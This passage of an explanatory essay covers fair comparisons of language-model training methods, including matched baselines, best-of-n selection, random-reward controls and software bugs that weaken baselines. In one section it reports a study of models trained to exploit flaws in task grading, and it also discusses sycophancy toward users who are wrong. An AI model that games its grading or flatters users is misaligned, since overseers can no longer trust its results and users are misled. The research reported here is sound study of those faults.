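Besides templates, Chandak and colleagues point to poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures (the setting for randomness) and tight limits on answer length as ways to mismeasure a baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature alone could move accuracy by up to 15 points, with the largest swings on small benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 7B model that Liu and colleagues trained scored 43.3 percent on that benchmark in their paper, but averaged 28.0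 percent over ten runs in the standardized evaluation.

Giving both models identical settings can still make the comparison unfair, since one temperature or template may suit the new model and hurt the baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each model separately, which is the right way to test what each model can do. If a company is committed to one template, however, it should test both models with that template, because the baseline's difficulty with it would then affect users.

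### Old habits and new learning

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, measured how much of a gain came from habits the model already had. Their main model, Qwen3-0.6B, can reason at length before it answers, but they trained it with a template that inserts an empty block where the reasoning would normally go. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy on 512 new competition problems rose from 44.0 to 70.4 percent, a gain of 26.4 points averaged over three runs. Its answers also grew from about 580 tokens to between 2,400 and 3,000. The training might have taught the model mathematics or taught it to reason despite the template.

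To find out, they looked at the weights, the roughly 600 million numbers that training adjusts. Small changes to the weights in some directions alter a model's answers far more than equally small changes in others. For a step of size ε in direction v, the KL divergence between the old and new answers is about

½ ε² vᵀFv,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to each change. Before training, the researchers had the model answer practice problems and used its answers to estimate six highly sensitive directions. They used no answer key, so the directions reflect how the model already tended to behave and contain nothing about which answers were right.

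Moving the untrained weights along just one of these directions raised accuracy by 13.8 points and made answers 4.2 times longer. The model wrote more words of reflection and took longer to commit to an answer. The experiment still depended partly on training, since the researchers copied the step size from a trained model.

They then divided the weight change from the 40 training steps into the part along the six directions and everything else, and applied each part to the untrained model:

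| Part of the weight change applied | Accuracy | Gain | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | | 577–586 |
| Six directions only | 59.7% | 15.7 | 2,347–3,626 |
| Everything else only | 51.5% | 7.5 | 699–970 |
| Both parts | 69.7% | 25.7 | 2,397–3,032 |

The six directions reproduced 15.7 of the 26.4 points and nearly all of the extra length. Everything else added 8.3 to 11.7 points, depending on the run. This part did depend on correct rewards. When the researchers replaced it with its equivalent from training on shuffled rewards, accuracy fell below that of the six directions alone.

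The measurement was easy to get wrong because the model runs with rounded weights. Subtracting the six directions before rounding removed too much and pushed the model slightly the opposite way. On a second set of problems, this mistake gave an accuracy of 45.7 percent, close to the untrained model's 45.5 percent, which suggested that training had taught nothing beyond those six directions. Correct subtraction gave 53.8 percent.

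I don't think the two parts are pure habit and pure learning. When the researchers blocked movement along the six directions throughout training, accuracy still rose by 15.6 points and answers still grew longer. The model could evidently pick up some of the same habits without those directions, so a little of the 7.5 points may be habit too.

A simpler check is to let both models reason. The researchers did this on 250 of the harder problems, with 256 answers to each, using a model from one run of 100 training steps:

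| Model | Reasoning suppressed, 8k-token limit | Reasoning allowed, 16k-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.8% | 61.4% |
| Trained for 100 steps | 62.9% | 68.6% |

With reasoning suppressed, training added 37.0 points. Allowing the untrained model to reason, with a longer limit, added 35.5 points. Under the matched template, training added 7.2 points. A model trained with reasoning allowed from the start gained only 2.6 points in 100 steps.

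Subtracting the 7.2 from the earlier 26.4 would be wrong because the 26.4 came from fewer steps, easier problems and three runs. On a broader set of 1,024 problems, the matched template gave a gain of 6.0 points, again from one run.

The token limit may explain part of the 7.2-point gap. It cut off 9.6 percent of the untrained model's answers and 1.6 percent of the trained model's. If the extra cut-off answers had been as accurate as the finished ones, completing them would have added about 5 points to the untrained model's score. That estimate is probably too high, because models tend to write longest on problems they can't solve, but a fairer limit would narrow the gap somewhat.

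Shorter answers still save money for a company that pays by the token. With reasoning suppressed, the trained model scored 62.9 percent using 3,577 tokens per answer, while the untrained model with reasoning allowed scored 61.4 percent using 6,407. The company would get about the same accuracy for a little over half the price.

Some of what the model learned was clearly new. In one test, each model continued 193 partly finished solutions in which one digit of the last step had been changed. The untrained model recovered the right answer 8.8 percent of the time. Shifting its weights along the most sensitive direction raised this to at most 17.9 percent, while 100 steps of training raised it to between 43 and 53 percent. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to answer grade-school problems with only a number and no written reasoning. Training raised its accuracy from 17.7 to 27.4 percent, which a habit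 of writing more cannot explain.

Lin, Fang and Yan tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning the template suppressed less, the six directions contributed less than the rest of the weight change. The finding that habits supplied about 60 percent of the gain is therefore specific to one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, under one template. A bad template will inflate a gain more when it hides more of the model's ability.

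### Keeping the best of several answers

The gain under the matched template nearly disappears if the model gets many attempts. With 256 answers to each hard problem, the untrained model found the right answer at least once on 92.8 percent of problems and the trained model on 93.2 percent. Training made a correct first answer more likely but hardly increased the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts.

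This matters because a company may deploy a model with best-of-n, letting a reward model pick the answer. Suppose a steady model always writes answers worth 6. An uneven model writes answers worth 8 on 30 percent of attempts and worth 4 on 65 percent. The other 5 percent are impressive-looking mistakes, which are worth 2 but which the reward model scores at 9. It scores everything else correctly. If both models draw the same number of answers, the uneven model's win rates are:

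| Answers drawn per prompt | Judged by the reward model | Judged by true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 30% |
| 4 | 82% | 64% |
| 32 | over 99% | 19% |

The steady model does better when each model writes one answer. With four answers each, the uneven model is better by either standard, because it will probably write at least one excellent answer. With 32, it will probably write at least one wrong answer that looks impressive, and the reward model will choose that answer. The uneven model is then the worse choice, even though its win rate from the reward model approaches 100 percent.

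Lin, Fang and Yan found a real reversal of the first kind. They trained a version of Qwen3-0.6B to match the untrained model's most common answer to each problem, right or wrong. After 100 steps, it was 16.9 points more accurate than the untrained model with one answer per problem, but 4.9 points less likely to produce a correct answer in 32 attempts, because it had converged on some of the untrained model's common mistakes. After 40 steps, it had been ahead on both measures. These figures assume that someone can always recognize the correct answer, which a reward model cannot do.

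Such reversals do not always occur. In the same experiment, training on correct answers improved both measures, by 32.5 and 7.4 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared several trained models with their starting points at one, five and ten answers and found no consistent loss from drawing more. But some gains shrank. For example, on AIME 2024, the reinforcement-learning model DeepScaleR was 9.0 points ahead of its starting model with one answer and only 0.2 points ahead with ten.

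Training can also account for the deployment procedure. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines an inference-time win rate, in which both policies use the same procedure, such as best-of-4, before the evaluator compares their outputs. The paper proves that for any such procedure, ordinary reinforcement learning with a drift penalty can find the best policy if it trains on a suitably transformed reward.

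For best-of-4, they replace each answer's reward with its percentile, u, among 100 answers from the starting model to the same prompt, then train on e^(10u) instead of u. Moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top now raises the reward about 150 times as much as moving one from the 40th to the 50th. With u alone, the two moves would count equally. The change suits best-of-4, which discards most mediocre answers. For safety, they instead penalize the lowest percentiles most, because an attacker can keep sampling until the model writes something harmful.

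This study used a reward model as the evaluator, larger than the one that supplied the training reward. In best-of-4 tests, the method's win rates against the starting model were up to 3 percent higher than the best rival's on helpfulness and up to 8 percent higher on summarization. When an attacker could pick the worst of several answers, the method's win rate on harmlessness was up to 5 percent higher. In simulations, two rewards that are optimal or nearly optimal for single answers did worse than the transformed reward under best-of-4. A comparison based on single answers could therefore pick the wrong training method for a product that uses best-of-4.

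Both sides also need the same number of attempts. By the n/(n + 1) formula, a policy that keeps the best of four answers wins 80 percent of comparisons against an identical policy that writes only one. Tu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning papers often give the trained model more attempts than its baseline, so part of the measured improvement comes from the extra sampling.

With real reward models, drawing too many answers per problem can lower accuracy. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* tested three language models on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, with 512 stored answers to each. As more answers were drawn per problem, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell, so the scores alone could not identify the best number to draw.

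The paper offers a way to estimate the quality of best-of-n from ratings of single answers. If F is the share of the model's answers to a prompt that score no higher than a given answer, best-of-n chooses that answer about

n × F^(n−1)

times as often as the model writes it. For best-of-4, an answer at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 2.9 and a median answer gets 0.5. A weighted average of the existing ratings then estimates how good the chosen answers would be, and the paper makes this more precise by adding predicted ratings for answers that nobody has rated.

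The estimate becomes unreliable when n is large. For best-of-64, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of 34 and one at the 90th has a weight of less than 0.1, so the result depends on a handful of ratings. The paper's cautious rule therefore chooses the n with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over a single answer, or a single answer if no bound is above zero. Comparing two training methods would require rated answers from both policies, because quality may peak at a different n for each.

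## Experiments that separate the two effects

Separating the effect of better target answers from the effect of a closer match between training and deployment requires more training runs. One extra run can be enough to answer the main question, and further runs can test whether the answer depends on the training conditions, tuning, or the ingredient that supposedly makes the new method work. Most published examples measure accuracy, so only their designs apply to reward-model win rates.

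### Retraining the old method

To make a matched baseline, researchers retrain the old method with the new method's starting model, prompts, format, computing power and source of example answers. The new model's lead over this baseline estimates the gain in target quality. This requires one training run and whatever tuning the old method needs.

Software bugs can break a baseline even when its starting model and training data match those of the method it is compared with. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* corrected comparisons in which methods that blend imitation with reinforcement learning had beaten SFT baselines. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on the same 46,000 mathematics problems, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, but the software used for the SFT baselines had two bugs.

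To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into micro-batches and adds up the weight changes computed from each before updating the model. A bug in a memory-saving option of DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, let only the first micro-batch's changes reach the update. A second bug counted every micro-batch equally regardless of length, so words in short answers counted for more than words in long ones. The new methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the first bug, the larger of the two, weakened only the method they were compared against.

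Fixing both bugs raised SFT's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0. An independent implementation of SFT scored 53.8, which is good evidence that the repair was complete. With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on the full set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best blended method. A shortened version scored 55.6 with a little over half the compute of LUFFY, a rival method, so extra compute does not explain the result. With Llama-3.1-8B, the repaired recipe scored 43.7 and the best rival scored 21.5.

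SRFT's poorly tuned SFT baseline used a learning rate one-tenth of that in the other papers. Better settings cut SRFT's lead over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1. SRFT also kept a small lead over the repaired recipe on tests of science and general knowledge, 62.5 to 59.9. Nobody has tried adding a blended stage to a properly trained SFT model, so the correction refutes the published comparisons but does not show that the blended methods are useless.

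*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) lists similar faults in preference-optimization software. A bug in a popular SFT program excluded the end-of-answer marker from the training loss, so models never learned to stop writing. Almost any competing model would probably have a high win rate against such a baseline. The paper also points out that new methods often get a larger hyperparameter search than their baselines. The paper that introduced SimPO, a method related to DPO that corrects for answer length, tried four times as many settings for SimPO as for DPO.

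A team can catch many of these faults with little effort by reproducing a published score for the old method before training anything new. It should also give the baseline a good prompt. Chandak and colleagues argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat its starting model prompted with a few worked examples, since adding examples requires no training.

### Training both methods under both conditions

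A matched baseline shows how much the new method adds under deployment conditions, but not whether it would have added as much under the old conditions. To test this, researchers also train a model with the new method under the old conditions. They then have four models, one for each combination of method and conditions, and they repeat the training of all four with different random seeds. With three seeds per model, this takes 12 training runs.

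The repeats matter because the interaction is harder to measure than a simple gap. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, and each of the four models has n runs, then

standard error of the gap between two models = σ√(2/n)

standard error of the interaction = σ√(4/n).

Measuring the interaction as precisely as a gap therefore takes twice as many runs of each model.

The study of the SFT bugs ran a crossed experiment of this kind, with the two repairs in place of method and conditions. Each figure is an average over three runs:

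| | DeepSpeed bug present | DeepSpeed bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting bug present | 48.3 | 53.4 |
| Weighting bug fixed | 49.1 | 54.0 |

The interaction is 54.0 − 53.4 − 49.1 + 48.3 = −0.2. The standard deviations across runs were between 0.2 and 0.9, which gives the interaction a standard error of about 0.7. The two repairs look independent, but three runs per condition cannot rule out an interaction of one point in either direction.

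Matrenok and colleagues compared DPO with their own method, QRPO, with and without an extra round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beforehand, and scored the outputs with the reward model ArmoRM. When they trained a Llama model directly on a dataset's answers, DPO averaged 0.1903 and QRPO 0.1879. When they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's preferred answers, DPO averaged 0.1943 and QRPO 0.1972. Which method scored higher therefore depended on the extra SFT, and the interaction, 0.0053, is about twice as large as either gap between the methods.

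However, they did not have the budget to repeat the training runs, so their error bars cover only the randomness in sampling answers from a finished model. If retraining shifted each score by a standard deviation of about 0.0013, an interaction this large would be only two standard errors from zero. The reversal is a good reason to run the crossed experiment with several seeds, but it doesn't yet establish which method benefits more from extra SFT.

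Crossed experiments can also mislead when the two sets of conditions differ in several ways at once. If the deployment version has new prompts, a new template and a better source of example answers, comparing the four models will not reveal which of these changes caused the interaction.

### Giving every method its best conditions

Identical training conditions, like identical decoding settings, can still favor one method. For example, QRPO may do better when trained on a stronger model's answers, and DPO when trained on the policy's own. To address this, Matrenok and colleagues tuned the training conditions along with the other settings.

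Their method, QRPO, learns from scores for single answers, whereas DPO needs pairs. The formula for the ideal policy contains an unknown constant for each prompt, which cancels only when two answers to that prompt are compared. QRPO replaces each reward with its percentile, u, among the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Those answers' percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the reward model, so the constant can be calculated. Training then pushes the policy π towards

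β log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) = u − β log(β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where β is the strength of the drift penalty.

The researchers compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL under six conditions. The model either did or did not have extra SFT on the dataset's preferred answers. It then trained on the dataset's answers, on the best and worst of six answers written by the model itself, or on two of those six chosen at random. For the Llama model and a dataset called Magpie-Air, the average rewards on new prompts were:

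| Extra SFT | Answers used for training | DPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Dataset's | 0.1903 | 0.1879 |
| No | Own, best and worst | 0.1761 | 0.1788 |
| No | Own, random pair | 0.1804 | 0.1804 |
| Yes | Dataset's | 0.1943 | 0.1972 |
| Yes | Own, best and worst | 0.1904 | 0.1851 |
| Yes | Own, random pair | 0.1907 | 0.1790 |

QRPO leads in two rows, ties in one and trails in three, but its best score is 0.0029 higher than DPO's best. DPO's score varies by 0.0182 across the rows, while the best scores of all four methods lie within 0.0039 of each other. A paper that compared QRPO's best row with DPO's worst would report a gap of 0.0211, about six-sevenths of which would come from the conditions.

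The next table shows each method's results under the conditions chosen for it using validation prompts. The first number in each cell is the average reward from ArmoRM, which also supplied the training signal. The second is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 0.1943, 47.7% | 0.1976, 49.2% | 0.1937, 46.3% | 0.1972, 50.6% |
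| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.1491, 39.4% | 0.1539, 47.0% | 0.1487, 39.5% | 0.1504, 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 0.1901, 42.1% | 0.1884, 44.0% | 0.1864, 40.7% | 0.1886, 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.1480, 38.8% | 0.1472, 38.8% | 0.1457, 31.5% | 0.1469, 38.8% |

Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO as consistently among the top performers. That is fair for the win rates, where QRPO comes first three times and ties for first once. But it never has the highest average reward, and on the Mistral model it is barely distinguishable from DPO and SimPO. With every method at its best, the evidence supports only a modest advantage on the Llama model.

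The best conditions also changed with the dataset. Magpie-Air's answers came from a stronger model, and most methods did best when trained on them after extra SFT. UltraFeedback's answers were worse than the Llama model's own, so extra SFT on them lowered the model's average reward from 0.1293 to 0.1219. Most methods did best there with answers the model had written itself. A fixed rule such as "always start with SFT" would have handicapped some baselines.

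This design takes a lot of compute. Each method needs 54 runs for every pairing of model and dataset, because there are nine combinations of learning rate and penalty under each of six conditions. The whole study, including a coding task, involved training 225 models per method.

Comparing each method's best run also favors lucky runs. If 54 runs differed only by chance, the best would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so a method with more variable runs would have a higher best score. Matrenok and colleagues chose the winners on one set of prompts and tested them on another. This prevents overfitting to the prompts but doesn't remove luck in training, because a model that happened to turn out well will do well on both sets. Retraining each method's winner with the same settings and new seeds would show how much of its score is repeatable.

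A company may not be able to use a method's best conditions. According to the paper, its best-scoring setup, which combines a weak drift penalty with a fixed dataset, would be unstable in a large training program that must serve many tasks. A company with such a program should tune only over conditions it could adopt.

### Training with random rewards

Another way to test a method is to remove the part that supposedly makes it work. If reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding better answers, assigning rewards at random should remove the improvement. Any improvement that remains must come from something else, such as practice with the format or an existing habit that training made more common.

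Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| Answers that earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 points |
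| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, and rewarding any boxed answer produced nearly half. The boxed-answer reward is the most direct control for a mismatched format.

Much of the improvement came from the model writing code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually rose to 95.6 percent. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training.

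The model's low starting score also inflated these gains. Against the baseline that Hochlehnert and colleagues remeasured, random rewards gained only about 6.5 points, which is under half the gain from correct rewards instead of three-quarters. The same caveat about mixed test setups applies. A team should therefore measure the starting model properly before interpreting the control.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues raise a more basic objection. If every answer has the same chance of a reward, no change to the policy can raise its expected reward, so an algorithm that follows the true gradient should on average leave the policy unchanged. In their experiments, RLOO and REBEL stayed flat under random rewards. PPO and GRPO drifted, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed and damaged it with another. GRPO showed a similar bias in a simple choice between two equally good options, favoring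 whichever one the policy already chose more often.

One possible cause is clipping, which limits how far PPO and GRPO can change a probability in one update. With a limit of 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, but one with a probability of 0.10 only to 0.12, so clipping may favor what the model already does. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably, although some runs still improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the model's output more predictable, which helps in some cases but not others.

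Memorized test questions are another possible explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each one, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The studies of random rewards also used different prompts, models and clipping settings, which makes it hard to choose between the explanations.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests when random rewards work by crossing several kinds of reward with two models and a range of tasks. SynLogic and KOR-Bench are collections of reasoning puzzles. The last column compares the two gains.

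| Model and task | Untrained | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Random gain as share of correct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0% | 46.4% | 6.8% | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | None |
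| Llama-3.1-8B, KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 56% |

The proposed explanation is that random rewards help when the untrained model can already solve a task given several attempts. Correct rewards helped in every row of the table. Random rewards improved both models on the Operation questions, even though neither model could complete those questions from partial text, so the effect does not require memorized questions.

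The 8.7-point gain on SynLogic fits this explanation less well, because the researchers classify SynLogic as a task the model is bad at. Given Oertell and colleagues' results, drift could also account for some of the smaller gains and losses. Still, the overall evidence is convincing that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but rarely teach it a new one.

Shao and colleagues recommend random and format rewards as standard baselines, and in a 2026 revision they warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability. For a method trained on a reward model, the equivalent control shuffles the scores among the answers to each prompt. This keeps the prompts and the distribution of scores but removes the information about which answer is better. The control takes as much compute as the original run, must use the same algorithm, and needs several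 seeds because performance may rise or fall by chance in a single run.

### Training without selection

Some methods sample several answers to each prompt from a model, select one, and train on it. The natural control is to train on a single unselected answer. If that works as well, the improvement comes from replacing the training answers, not from choosing good ones.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself. They first fine-tuned models to misbehave, for example by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Each model then wrote and selected new answers to other prompts, and they fine-tuned it on those. The table shows the change in how often Llama-3.1-8B exploited the grading, which it had done 22.8 percent of the time:

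| Candidate answers per prompt | Chosen by the model's confidence | Chosen by a separate ranking model | Chosen by the model's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | −17.1% | −14.6% | −22.0% |
| 4 | −19.5% | +4.9% | −7.3% |
| 16 | −9.8% | −9.8% | −7.3% |

These are probably relative changes, although the paper defines its effects in percentage points. A companion table with the same starting rate lists a fall of 39.0 percent, which would put the rate below zero if it were measured in points.

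Training without selection did best in two columns and came close to the best result in the other. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause was the shift in the training answers when the model relabelled the prompts. They also found little relation between an answer's score and whether it showed the misbehaviour. Selecting high-scoring answers cannot reduce a fault that is equally common at every score. A team can check for this before training by having people rate a sample of answers from each part of the score range.

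A larger control trained four models, with five seeds each, on the single answer each model produced by always choosing the most likely next word. This lowered grading exploits by an average of 7.1 points, more than three of the five selection methods did. But training on answers that the separate ranking model chose from the outputs of different decoding methods lowered them by 27.7 points, so relabelling did not fully explain the reduction.

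The results were different for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The control, which trained on unselected answers, barely changed it (−0.7 points), while four of the five methods raised it by between 4.2 and 7.8 points. This is only weak evidence that the methods themselves caused the increase, because only one of the differences from the control was statistically significant and most of the methods also sampled their answers more randomly than the control did.

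These experiments measured misbehavior using language-model judges rather than reward-model win rates, but the pattern was similar when the reward model Skywork selected the answers. Labelling and retraining an 8-billion-parameter model took 50 to 110 minutes on two GPUs, so omitting this control is hard to excuse at that scale.

### What the possible results mean

The same result can have more than one cause, so each reading needs a check.

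| Result | Likely reading | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| The gain vanishes against the matched baseline | The new method won by matching deployment better | The matched baseline has enough headroom for a gain to show |
| The gain survives against the matched baseline | The new method has better targets or is easier to optimize | The baseline reproduces a published score, and an independent evaluator agrees |
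| The gain is large under old conditions and small under matched ones | The new method copes better with mismatch | The matched models are not saturated |
| The gain appears only under matched conditions | The new method needs data close to deployment | The interaction holds across several seeds |
| The gain appears only under a saturated evaluator | Hard scoring is turning tiny differences into wins | People prefer the new answers in a sample of close wins |
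| The gain appears only under an evaluator with more headroom | Saturation was hiding a real improvement | The second evaluator does not simply favor length or style |
| The order changes when each method has its best conditions | The original conditions favored one method | Retraining the winners gives the same order |
| Random rewards reproduce most of the gain | Training brought out existing habits, or the algorithm drifted | The gain appears with several seeds and with RLOO or REBEL |
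| Training without selection reproduces the gain | Relabelling caused it | Both versions sampled answers in the same way |

A gain that vanishes after matching is the easiest result to misread, because matching can also saturate the baseline's reward. Suppose the original baseline had plenty of headroom, but matching brings it within 0.1 reward units of the maximum. The new method's soft win rate then can't exceed 52.5 percent, however good its answers are. The team should therefore measure the matched baseline's headroom.

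### If there is money for only one more run

A team that can afford one more training run should spend it on the matched baseline. A practical procedure is:

1. List every difference between the new model's training and the old baseline's, including the starting model, prompts, example answers, template, answer limit and amount of training. Decide which of these belong to the method itself.
2. Test the existing models with templates and decoding settings that suit them, and read some answers to confirm that they finish. This may remove part of the gain before any training.
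3. Retrain the old method with everything else the same as for the new one. Use settings known to work well for the old method, and choose the stopping point on separate validation prompts.
4. Have the evaluator compare the new model directly with the matched baseline on fresh deployment prompts. Report wins, ties, losses, average reward and headroom, and have people judge a random sample.

No other single run would show whether to adopt the new method. Training the new method under the old conditions would show how it performs with data the team no longer intends to use. A random-reward run would test whether the reward matters, but not whether the old method could do as well, and one seed would be unreliable. Repeating the new method's run would measure random variation in training but leave the comparison unfair.

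The team can also deploy the matched baseline. If it does as well as the new model, the team can keep the old method and still benefit from the better-matched data.

A small lead is weak evidence when each method has been run only once. The SFT runs in the software-bug study had standard deviations of up to 0.9 points. If both methods vary that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A 1-point lead would therefore justify running each method again before making a costly change of method, while a 6-point lead would be hard to attribute to the random seed.
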